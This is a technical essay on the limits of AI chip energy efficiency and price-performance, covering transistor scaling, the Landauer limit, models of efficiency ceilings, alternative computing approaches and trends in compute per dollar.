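Engineers have also changed the transistor itself. In 2011, Intel began producing transistors with a fin-shaped channel and a gate on three sides of it. This design leaks less at a given threshold voltage, so it can run at a lower supply voltage. Horowitz (2014) estimated the reduction at 100 to 200 millivolts, from a supply of around 1 volt. That saves 19–36% of the switching energy, but a manufacturer can make this change only once.

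The newest designs, called gate-all-around, replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets and wrap the gate around all four sides of each. TSMC's first process of this kind, N2, entered volume production in 2025. Gate-all-around brings the transistor closer to the 60-millivolt ideal but cannot surpass it. According to IEEE's 2020 roadmap, the design allows a lower supply voltage, but not continuous reductions.

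Backside power delivery moves the power wiring from the front of the chip to the back. This leaves more room for the signal wires on the front, and less power is lost because it no longer passes through 15 or more layers of metal to reach the transistors.

From the early 2030s, chip makers may also stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit instead of placing them side by side. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* gives a density gain of more than 1.5 times for this design. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area but doesn't reduce the energy each one uses, so heat becomes harder to remove.

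Getting below 60 millivolts would require a switch that does not rely on electrons crossing a thermal barrier in the usual way. The Intel essay calls for a transistor that works below 0.3 volts, where switching would use about a fifth as much energy as at 0.65 volts. One candidate lets electrons tunnel through the barrier, but tunnelling transistors have delivered too little current. Another adds a ferroelectric layer to the gate to amplify the effect of the gate voltage. *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* reports simulations in which such a layer kept fin transistors on or near the roadmap's targets for two more nodes but did not get them below 60 millivolts.

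### What the foundries report

Foundries, which manufacture chips designed by others, publish the gains they expect from each process. TSMC, the largest foundry, gives the power saved at the same speed and the increase in density. Area shrinks with the square of length, so the square root of the density gain is roughly the factor by which lengths shrink. The table compares TSMC's figures with what each rule predicts from that factor.

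| New process | Compared with | Density gain | Energy saving at fixed voltage | Energy saving under cube law | Saving TSMC gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 3× (logic) | 1.7× | 5.2× | 2.2× |
| N2P | N3E | 1.2× (logic) | 1.10× | 1.31× | 1.56× |
| A16 | N2P | up to 1.10× (chip) | 1.05× | 1.15× | 1.18–1.25× |
| A14 | N2 | over 1.2× (logic) | 1.10× | 1.31× | up to 1.43× |

As expected, the step from N16 to N7, which was in wide use before 2020, cut energy by more than the fixed-voltage rule predicts but by much less than the cube law predicts.

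In the newer steps, the saving exceeds the cube law's prediction. Lengths shrank by only 5–10%, so most of the saving must come from something other than shrinking. N2P replaces N3E's fin transistors with gate-all-around ones, and A16 adds power delivery from the back of the chip. A better transistor also switches faster at a given voltage, so a designer who wants only the old speed can lower the voltage. Density has grown little by comparison. N2P fits 1.2 times as much logic into a given area as N3E, but only 1.15 times as much circuitry across a whole chip, which also includes memory. A generation under Dennard's rules would have doubled both.

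These are a manufacturer's figures for the best case. A customer who uses some of the improvement to raise the clock speed saves less energy. New nodes also arrive more slowly than they used to, about every three years according to Tom's Hardware. An efficiency gain of 1.43 to 1.56 times every three years is 13–16% a year. The next few years are unlikely to be much better. Wccftech reports that TSMC planned to begin mass production of A16 in late 2026, with products in 2027 or 2028. It also reports that A13, the successor to A14, will reduce area by 6%.

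### Measured trends in operations per joule

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per joule doubles at a regular interval. In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that it had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers. Koomey re-analysed the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, which means annual growth fell from 54% to 31%. An article in Electronic Design rounds the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years, equivalent to gains of 100-fold and 16-fold per decade.

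Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000. The Intel engineers put it around 2005, and The Shape of Code puts it in 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising. The dates differ because voltages gradually fell behind the shrinking of transistors before they levelled off. The Shape of Code's fitted curves show the same slowdown in the energy of a single transistor switch, which fell by about 41% a year at first and by about 20% a year later.

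Koomey's figures describe computers working at full output. Between 2008 and 2016, efficiency in typical use improved faster, because manufacturers cut the power that idle machines draw. That helps laptops, but it does little for training chips, which run under heavy load for weeks at a time.

Supercomputer efficiency has grown slightly faster than Koomey's later trend. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the maximum efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, or 35% a year. For machine learning chips, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates an improvement of 40% a year. The highest FP16 efficiencies at that time were 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for Meta's MTIA chip and 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100.

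FP16 efficiency continued to rise with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but more slowly. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second, without sparsity, and up to 1,000 watts, or 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. That is 1.6 times the figure for the H100, which came out about two years earlier, a gain of roughly 26% a year. In FP4 the B200 reaches about 9 × 10^12 operations per joule. Moving from FP16 on the H100 to FP4 on the B200 therefore gives more than six times as many operations per joule, though each one is less precise.

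### How much of the gain came from transistors

Frank and Edwards compared the world's fastest supercomputers of 1997 and 2022, ASCI Red and Frontier. Frontier did about 41,600 times as many 64-bit operations per joule. They attribute a factor of 200 to better transistors and a factor of 208 to everything else, so each contributed about half of the growth. That period includes several years when voltages were still falling quickly.

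Transistors' share of efficiency growth has since shrunk. If efficiency grows by 40% a year and new processes contribute 13–16% a year, as TSMC's recent figures imply, transistors account for 35–44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. At the roadmap's 5% a year, they account for about 14%. These shares are rough because Rahman's trend also covers years when new processes brought larger gains, such as the step from N16 to N7.

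Comparing the H100 and B200 is a more direct test, because TSMC makes both on closely related versions of its 5-nanometre process and their transistors are nearly the same. Most of the B200's 1.6-fold gain over the H100 in FP16 must therefore have come from the chip's design, and the further fourfold gain in FP4 came from the number format.

Specialised circuits save energy mainly by reducing the instruction handling and memory access around each calculation. A general-purpose processor uses 20–40 picojoules to fetch, decode and schedule an instruction, while a 16-bit multiplication takes about 1.1. An AI chip uses one instruction to start a large block of multiplications, so the energy for that instruction is spread across them. It also passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next instead of returning them to memory. Markov cites a 500-fold improvement in efficiency from circuits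 built only for decoding video, but notes that such chips are expensive to design and often cannot adapt to new algorithms.

Each further round of specialisation brings a smaller gain. Control circuits fill 30% of the area of one typical general-purpose processor core but only 2% of TPU v2, so there is little control circuitry left to remove. If gains from design and number formats ran out and only transistors improved, at 5–16% a year, chips would become between 1.6 and 4.4 times as efficient in a decade, compared with 29 times at 40% a year.

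## How much energy efficiency is left before physics stops it

Efficiency gains from new transistors can slow long before they reach a physical limit, so a slowdown does not show how much improvement is left. That depends on the minimum energy needed to switch a transistor reliably, the number of switches per operation, and the energy lost in the wires between transistors.

### The Landauer limit and reliable switching

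In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that loss of disorder in the cell has to be made up by heat released into its surroundings. The minimum is:

heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Experiments agree with this result, although some philosophers of physics consider the usual derivation circular. In 2016, researchers flipped a magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the limit. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit faster takes extra energy in proportion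 to the speed, so a useful computer could approach the limit but not reach it.

A bit stored with so little energy would not last, because heat can push it over its energy barrier, just as heat pushes electrons over the barrier in a transistor that is off. For a barrier of height E, the probability of this is roughly e^(-E/kT) per attempt. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that probability is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one opportunity for error per cycle, the chip has about 1.3 × 10^25 opportunities a day. To keep errors below one a day, the barrier must be about 58 kT, or 84 times the Landauer limit.

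Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the theoretical minimum energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the floor at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10^-18 joules). The paper calculates from simulations that one of today's gate-all-around transistors uses 30–50 attojoules per switch, which is roughly 100 times that floor and more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit.

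### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Ho and colleagues estimated how many 4-bit operations per joule a CMOS chip could perform if engineers optimised everything for energy efficiency. They add the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They gave each parameter a range:

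| Parameter | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for energy per switch is slightly wider than that of earlier published estimates. At its lowest value, about 7 kT, roughly one switching attempt in 1,400 would fail, so a chip running at that energy would need error correction.

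Ho and colleagues base the number of switches on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can merge some of the gates. In a typical chip, only about 10% of transistors switch in any cycle, which gives the lower value of 30. For the upper value, they assume that nearly all 300 switch and that control circuits and other overheads multiply the number by ten. This overhead seems realistic given the H100, which has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

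The upper end of the range for wire capacitance is today's value, and the industry's roadmap projects no improvement through 2037. Replacing the silicon dioxide between wires with a better insulator could reduce capacitance about fourfold at most. Wider gaps between wires would also help, but signals would have farther to travel across the larger chip, and even light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. A tenfold reduction in capacitance is therefore optimistic.

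Ho and colleagues estimated from the H100's power that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, or five times the gate pitch. They assumed a supply of 1 volt and attributed all of the chip's power to wires. Both assumptions are too high, but they offset each other. At 0.7 volts, with wires using half the power, the result is still about 240 nanometres. Five times the roadmap's final gate pitch of 38 nanometres gives the upper value of 190 nanometres. The lower value uses 2.5 nanometres, their estimate of the narrowest possible transistor. They also assume that each switch charges one wire, so the range for wires matches the range for switches.

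In theory, CMOS circuits can work at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Studies of actual circuit designs found that energy per operation was lowest near 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so leak for longer. Ho and colleagues set their lower value at 0.1 volts to leave some margin, and took the upper value from the roadmap.

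The calculation excludes leakage, which is reasonable at ordinary voltages. Fin-shaped transistors can leak as little as 0.2 picoamps each, so 80 billion of them would waste only a hundredth of a watt. At 0.1 volts, though, a transistor's current when on can be at most about 46 times its current when off, so leakage becomes important again.

### The range for wires and the combined result

Multiplying the extreme values gives 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule for switching alone. For wires alone, the paper's stated inputs give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The paper reports 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, so its upper end is too low by a factor of ten.

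The error probably did not affect the main result, because the simulation seems to have used the stated inputs rather than the printed range. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 4.4 × 10^15, and a chip that also spends energy on switching must average less than that. The published average for wires and switching together is higher, at 4.7 × 10^15.

In that simulation, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew values for all the parameters, treating every factor of ten within a range as equally likely. Because some parameters may be related (smaller transistors might also allow lower voltages, for example), they included correlations of random strength and reversed their direction in half of the draws.

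The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per operation. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. If every parameter takes the middle value of its range, switching and wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules, and the chip reaches 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The average over the draws is lower because either switching or wires often uses much more energy than the other and accounts for most of the total.

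### Converting the ceiling into years

The H100 has no FP4 arithmetic, so Ho and colleagues converted their FP4 result to FP16. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² one-bit products, so multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the energy. That gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The range within one standard deviation of this estimate is about a 40-fold to 1,000-fold improvement.

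A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, chips would reach the ceiling 15 to 23 years after the H100's launch in 2022, between about 2037 and 2045. It could take as little as 11 years if only a 40-fold improvement is possible, or as long as 30 if a 1,000-fold improvement is.

These dates assume that efficiency keeps growing at its past rate until it reaches the ceiling. If all further gains came from better transistors, at the 5–16% a year calculated above, a 207-fold improvement would take 36 to 109 years. Forecasters who assume steady growth up to the ceiling may therefore miss an earlier slowdown.

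### How much of the room the newest chips have used

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, entered full production in 2026. Nvidia lists peak speeds of 4 × 10^15 operations per second in FP16, 17.5 × 10^15 in FP8 and 35 × 10^15 in FP4. It also advertises 50 × 10^15 in FP4, but that figure depends on skipping zeros. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that the chip has two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts.

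Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a chip for running trained models that performs over 10^16 FP4 operations per second using at most 750 watts. Heise's *Microsoft Azure* reproduces a comparison table from Microsoft that also covers Google's TPU v7, whose power is estimated at 1,000 watts. The table below gives trillions of operations per joule at peak speed, without sparsity.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
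|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | none listed |
| Maia 200 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |
| Ceiling, by the model above | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |

In FP16, the best of these chips is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which reduces the remaining possible improvement from 207-fold (7.7 doublings) to about 125-fold. The industry has used 0.7 of those doublings in about four years. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 in FP16 because Nvidia doubled the width of its arithmetic units only for FP8 and FP4. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet by Nvidia that most training and inference will move to shorter formats.

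Progress in FP8 has been faster. Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, or 1.4 to 1.8 doublings. The ceiling is 120 to 155 times Rubin's efficiency in FP8 and 240 to 310 times in FP4. The upper estimates of Rubin's efficiency are probably too favourable because they come from dividing the listed peak by the lower power setting.

A designer can also improve one number format's efficiency at the expense of another's. NVIDIA raised FP4 speed by 50% between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra but left FP8 speed unchanged, while maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. At full power, efficiency therefore rose by 29% in FP4 and fell by 14% in FP8.

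Rubin's gain over the H100 is also 1.6-fold when the rest of the system is counted. NVIDIA allows 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, including processors and networking, or 1.3 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule. With Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server, the H100 performs about 0.8 × 10^12 per joule.

### The conversion between number formats

The remaining room for efficiency gains differs between formats partly because chips gain less from switching from FP16 to FP4 than the 16-fold conversion implies. The B200 performs four times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16, and Maia 200 and Rubin perform eight to nine times as many. Converted at 16-fold, the H100's FP16 efficiency would equal 2.3 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, more than even Rubin achieves.

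There are physical reasons to expect a smaller factor. The energy a multiplier uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. Nvidia's chips have also added up FP16 products in 32-bit numbers since 2017, and that part of the work does not shrink when the inputs have fewer bits. But the ratios on real chips also depend on how much silicon the designers devoted to each format.

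If the conversion from FP4 to FP16 used a factor of eight, the FP16 ceiling would be 5.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 420 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207 times. Comparing the FP4 ceiling with Rubin's FP4 efficiency avoids the conversion and leaves room for about eight more doublings, which would take 16 to 25 years from 2026 at past rates of improvement.

### Voltage and transistor size

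With the other parameters in the middle of their ranges, raising the supply voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts lowers the efficiency ceiling from 1.6 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule. Going from the shortest wires to the longest lowers it slightly less, from 1.5 × 10^16 to 3.7 × 10^15.

Energy use depends more strongly on voltage than Ho and colleagues' model implies. The model includes voltage only in the term for wires, but the energy of each transistor switch also depends on it, as capacitance times voltage squared (CV²). Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads for a current transistor. At that capacitance, even the model's highest energy per switch, 10^-18 joules, requires a supply of about 0.125 volts. The middle of the model's range requires either a supply of 0.05 volts at the same capacitance or a capacitance 22 times smaller at 0.25 volts.

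The industry does not plan much lower voltages or much smaller transistors. Its roadmap ends at 0.6 volts, with a gate pitch only a fifth shorter than today's. A chip with that voltage, today's gate capacitance, 190 nanometres of ordinary wire per transistor and 300 switches per operation would use 11 femtojoules per FP4 operation, making it only five to six times as efficient as Rubin. Most of the estimated room for efficiency gains therefore depends on one or both of those changes.

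*Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (McCourt, Fiete and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that circuits can work at very low voltages. An ordinary logic gate corrects small errors in its input voltage, giving an output closer to a clean 0 or 1. Manufacturing makes some transistors stronger than others, and at very low voltages this imbalance often stops a gate from doing this. Engineers had assumed that one failed gate would ruin the whole circuit.

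In simulations, McCourt and colleagues found that a gate that fails at low voltage merely passes on a slightly weaker signal, which the next healthy gate can repair. The circuit gives a wrong answer only when a cluster of k gates fails together:

chance of circuit failure ≈ ½ × number of gates × (chance of gate failure)^k

At a supply of about 0.08 volts, k is roughly 8. At that value, if one gate in 100 fails, a circuit of 1,000 gates fails with a probability of about 5 × 10^-14. In simulations of two adders and two multipliers with very different wiring, at supplies of about 0.08 to 0.13 volts, k differed between the circuits by less than 10%.

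These simulations cover only steady voltages, so they leave out leakage, timing errors and random noise. On a gate with a capacitance of 64 attofarads, heat alone makes the voltage fluctuate by about 8 millivolts, which is negligible at 0.7 volts but not at 0.1. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a theory for calculating how these fluctuations affect the output of a low-voltage CMOS gate.

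McCourt and colleagues propose limiting leakage by dividing the arithmetic into very short stages, so that few transistors sit idle. They would correct random errors with codes, one of which stores a 12-bit number in 19 bits. They expect this design to cut the energy of running AI models by a factor of 10 to 100, but they have not built a chip. Their result makes the 0.1-volt end of the range more plausible, though only for circuits designed to tolerate errors.

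### Memory traffic

Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, not the long ones that bring data from memory. But their survey of energy use lists about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from a separate memory chip. At that rate, fetching a 4-bit number takes about 20 picojoules, as much energy as 300 to 400 FP4 operations on Rubin. At the estimated efficiency ceiling, the same energy would power about 94,000 operations.

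Chips can spread this energy over many operations by using each number many times. In a matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies each number in one matrix by a whole row or column of the other. Mamaluy and colleagues report that the largest layers of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, multiply a matrix with about a million rows, one per token, and 12,288 columns by a 12,288 × 49,152 matrix. If the chip reads or writes every number once, it performs about 19,500 operations per number.

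Memory traffic would then add about 1 femtojoule per operation, five times the energy that Ho and colleagues estimate for the arithmetic. The ceiling would fall to about 8 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, or 40 to 50 times Rubin's efficiency. Real chips cannot hold such large matrices, so they would use more energy reading some numbers repeatedly. They could save energy by keeping results on the chip between layers, or by using memory that needs less energy per bit. Memory traffic is probably the model's most important omission, because a chip could reach the ceiling only if memory improved almost as much as arithmetic.

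### Lower and higher estimates of the ceiling

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the limit much closer, at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which it describes as the typical estimate for CMOS. The paper cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their model gives 0.2 femtojoules in FP4 and 3.4 in FP16.

A floor of 100 femtojoules is also hard to interpret without a number format. In FP16, the most efficient chip in the table uses about 430 femtojoules per operation, so the floor would allow roughly a fourfold improvement. In FP4, Maia 200 and Rubin are already below the floor. Maia 200 uses 74 femtojoules, or 87 if its power is 880 watts as in Heise's table, and Rubin uses 51 to 66. If a multiplication and an addition together count as one operation, Rubin uses 103 to 131 femtojoules and could hardly improve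 further. That interpretation can soon be tested against future FP4 chips.

Mamaluy and colleagues accept a far lower minimum energy for a single switch but doubt that digital arithmetic can approach it, because one multiplication and addition involves thousands of switches and their wiring. They set a target of 1–100 femtojoules per operation and argue that better digital transistors alone cannot meet it. Their figures for digital arithmetic come from Horowitz's 2014 survey, so they do not reflect recent transistors or 4-bit formats.

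They also estimate that present systems use 10–100 picojoules per operation, which makes the possible gain look larger. An H100 training in FP16 at 40% utilisation uses about 3.5 picojoules, even with Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling. The US Department of Energy's draft roadmap has the comparable aim of making microelectronics 100 times as efficient within ten years and 1,000 times within twenty. The ten-year target would require efficiency to grow 58% a year, compared with the 40% that Rahman measured for AI chips.

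*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough research note, gives a much higher ceiling. It adopts the 200-fold estimate for present technology, then considers hardware that reaches the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Raising this to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, more than a million times as many as today's chips achieve.

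Forethought's figure is about 25,000 times the FP8 ceiling in the table. Most of the gap comes from two assumptions behind the ceiling: a reliable switch uses 60 times the Landauer limit, which is the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 switches. Forethought's figure instead assumes 10 erasures per operation, each at the Landauer limit. Nobody has designed a circuit that does this, so the figure is best read as an upper bound for any computer that erases information.

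### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough extra bits to recover them. Once the computer has its answer, it can run the earlier steps backwards to return those bits to their starting values without losing information.

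Reversible logic does not save energy by itself, because the hardware must also recover the charge it uses. An ordinary gate connects suddenly to the full supply voltage and turns all of the CV² per cycle into heat. In adiabatic circuits, the supply voltage instead rises and falls gradually. If each rise takes a time T, much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC (its resistance times its capacitance), the energy lost in charging is roughly:

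energy lost ≈ CV² × RC / T

Raising a circuit's voltage ten times more slowly cuts the energy lost tenfold, and most of the remaining energy can return to the supply. But the circuit then does about a tenth as much work per second.

At present prices this is a poor trade for training. In the example at the start, using the chips cost $20 million and the electricity cost $3.3 million. Chips that ran ten times slower on a tenth of the energy per operation would save about $3 million in electricity, but the company would need ten times as many chips. Reversible chips would make more sense if hardware became much cheaper, or if a company could not get more power at any price.

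Ho and colleagues exclude adiabatic circuits because they are very hard to build in digital CMOS, where signals that take different times to arrive would disrupt the gradual charging they rely on. In 2025 Forethought wrote only that reversible computing "could conceivably go further" than the Landauer limit. All the chips compared above, including Rubin and Maia 200, use ordinary irreversible logic, so the case for training AI models with reversible computing rests on physical theory, not on the performance of any AI chip in use.

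### Optical and analog computing

Light can carry data without charging a long wire, so the energy per bit hardly depends on distance. In 2026 the chip industry uses optics mainly for communication. Chu and colleagues describe a version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch with 32 optical converters built into each chip package, though they expect versions with separate, pluggable converters to be more common. Such links reduce the energy needed to move data between racks and could ease the problem of data traffic, but they don't change the energy of a multiplication, because electronic circuits still do the arithmetic.

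Analog chips do arithmetic differently from digital chips. In one common design, a grid of memory cells stores a model's parameters as electrical conductances (how easily current flows). The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The grid can therefore multiply and add without switching thousands of transistors or moving the parameters out of memory.

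The test results are promising but do not show a large lead. Katti and colleagues report that HERMES, an IBM research chip of this kind, performs up to 9.8 × 10^12 operations per joule in its low-precision mode and 2.5 × 10^12 in its high-precision mode. They compare it with 5.65 × 10^12 for the H100, but that FP8 figure assumes sparsity and would be half as large without it. In its low-precision mode, HERMES roughly matches Rubin in FP8 despite using a much older 14-nanometre process, so a version made on a newer process might do better. IBM would first have to deal with memory cells that vary from one to the next and hold relatively few parameters per unit of area.

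Other chips imitate the brain by sending brief pulses only when there is something to communicate. Intel's Loihi 2 reaches 15 × 10^12 operations per joule. It is a digital CMOS chip, so the same limits on switches and wires apply. Its software is also less mature than that for GPUs. Katti and colleagues expect such hardware to be used first in sensors and robots, and consider it unlikely to run alongside GPUs in data centres soon. Most of these chips cannot train models. Developers train a model on conventional hardware such as GPUs and then copy it over, so for now these chips could reduce the energy needed to run AI models but not to train them.

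## What a dollar of computing buys and why it has kept rising

AI companies spend far more on chips than on the electricity to run them, so the cost of training compute depends mainly on price-performance. In August 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimated how price-performance had changed from the first quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025, using 24 AI chips that cover most of the market. For each quarter, Somala divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips with larger sales count for more. The fitted trend shows price-performance growing 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

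Much of this growth came with the introduction of Blackwell chips. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought a year earlier, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more. The three years of data thus cover little more than one change of chip generation, and the estimated growth rate depends on how the trend line is fitted. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

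### What the 49% counts

To compare chips that use different number formats, Somala multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores 1.6 × 10^16 "bit-operations" per second in both FP16 and FP8. Halving the length of the numbers raises a chip's score only if it more than doubles the chip's speed.

This affects the result because of one chip, Nvidia's GB300, whose Blackwell Ultra generation raised FP4 speed by 50% but left FP8 speed unchanged. In Somala's data, the GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 1.76 times for the older GB200. The whole difference comes from FP4, and for a company that trains in FP8, the GB300 is slightly worse value than the GB200. Refitting the trend to the quarterly figures without the FP4 increase gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

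Number formats also complicate longer comparisons. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is again 49% a year. But the comparison sets the GB300's 4-bit speed against the P100's 16-bit speed. Per dollar, the GB300 performs about:

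- 24 times as many FP16 operations (42% a year)
- 37 times as many bit-operations (49% a year)
- 145 times as many operations if all formats count equally (74% a year)

The last figure is the relevant one for a legal threshold that ignores precision, provided that developers can train in four bits.

Somala's measure also leaves out servers, networking and electricity, and it uses peak speeds, which real workloads do not reach. Memory accounts for a large part of the gap between peak and real speeds. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, analysed 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. FP16 speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) per dollar grew by only 7.8%. The cost of running a program that spends most of its time waiting for data has therefore fallen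 much more slowly than the headline figures imply.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

An earlier series from Epoch AI showed growth of 37% a year. It compares leading data-centre GPUs at their release, so each chip counts once, regardless of how many were later sold. It takes each chip's price as one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, which includes the cost of processors and connections. The two series also adjust for inflation differently, one with consumer prices and the other with a producer price index for the data industry.

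Because of these differences in method, the estimates cannot be reconciled exactly, but they are compatible. The earlier figure lies within Somala's 90% interval, and most of the gap disappears once the GB300's extra FP4 speed is removed. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data are also consistent with these estimates. For the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year and price by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year. Adjusting their prices for inflation would add a few percentage points to that rate.

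Other estimates are lower still, at about 30% a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) and 32% in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026), which has performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Over a decade, price-performance grows 14-fold at 30% a year, 23-fold at 37% and 54-fold at 49%. For a long forecast, 37–40% is easier to defend than 49% because it is based on many generations of chips.

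Even the long record includes gains that chip makers cannot repeat. Nvidia added FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that together these raised FP16 speed about tenfold. A tenfold gain over the 18 years of their data equals 14% a year, more than a third of the growth in speed per dollar. Epoch AI separates out similar gains in its hardware database, where raw operations per second grew by about 20% a year before counting tensor cores and shorter number formats.

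### Where the gains in speed came from

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published two breakdowns of how the speed of a single chip has grown. Both start with the K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations per second. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) ends with the H100, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) continues to the B200. Dividing the figures in the second by those in the first gives the gain from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, the B200's.

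| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 2× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | none |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.2× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | none |
| Silicon area | none | 2× | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 4.8× |

These speeds are for running models with sparsity, so ordinary training gained less. Dally's breakdown also probably understates manufacturing's contribution. It measures each process's contribution by performance per watt, but denser processes also made room for the extra multipliers that complex instructions use. With that caveat, a threefold gain in 12 years is about 10% a year, within the 5–16% calculated above for recent and planned processes.

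Smaller transistors contributed very little to Blackwell's gain over the previous generation, since both use versions of the same process. By Dally's figures, the process supplied only 12% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. FP16 speeds support this. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, but it consists of two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the H100's single piece. Dally said in the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by adding the second piece. Speed per square millimetre rose by only about 15%, and some of that must have come from better design.

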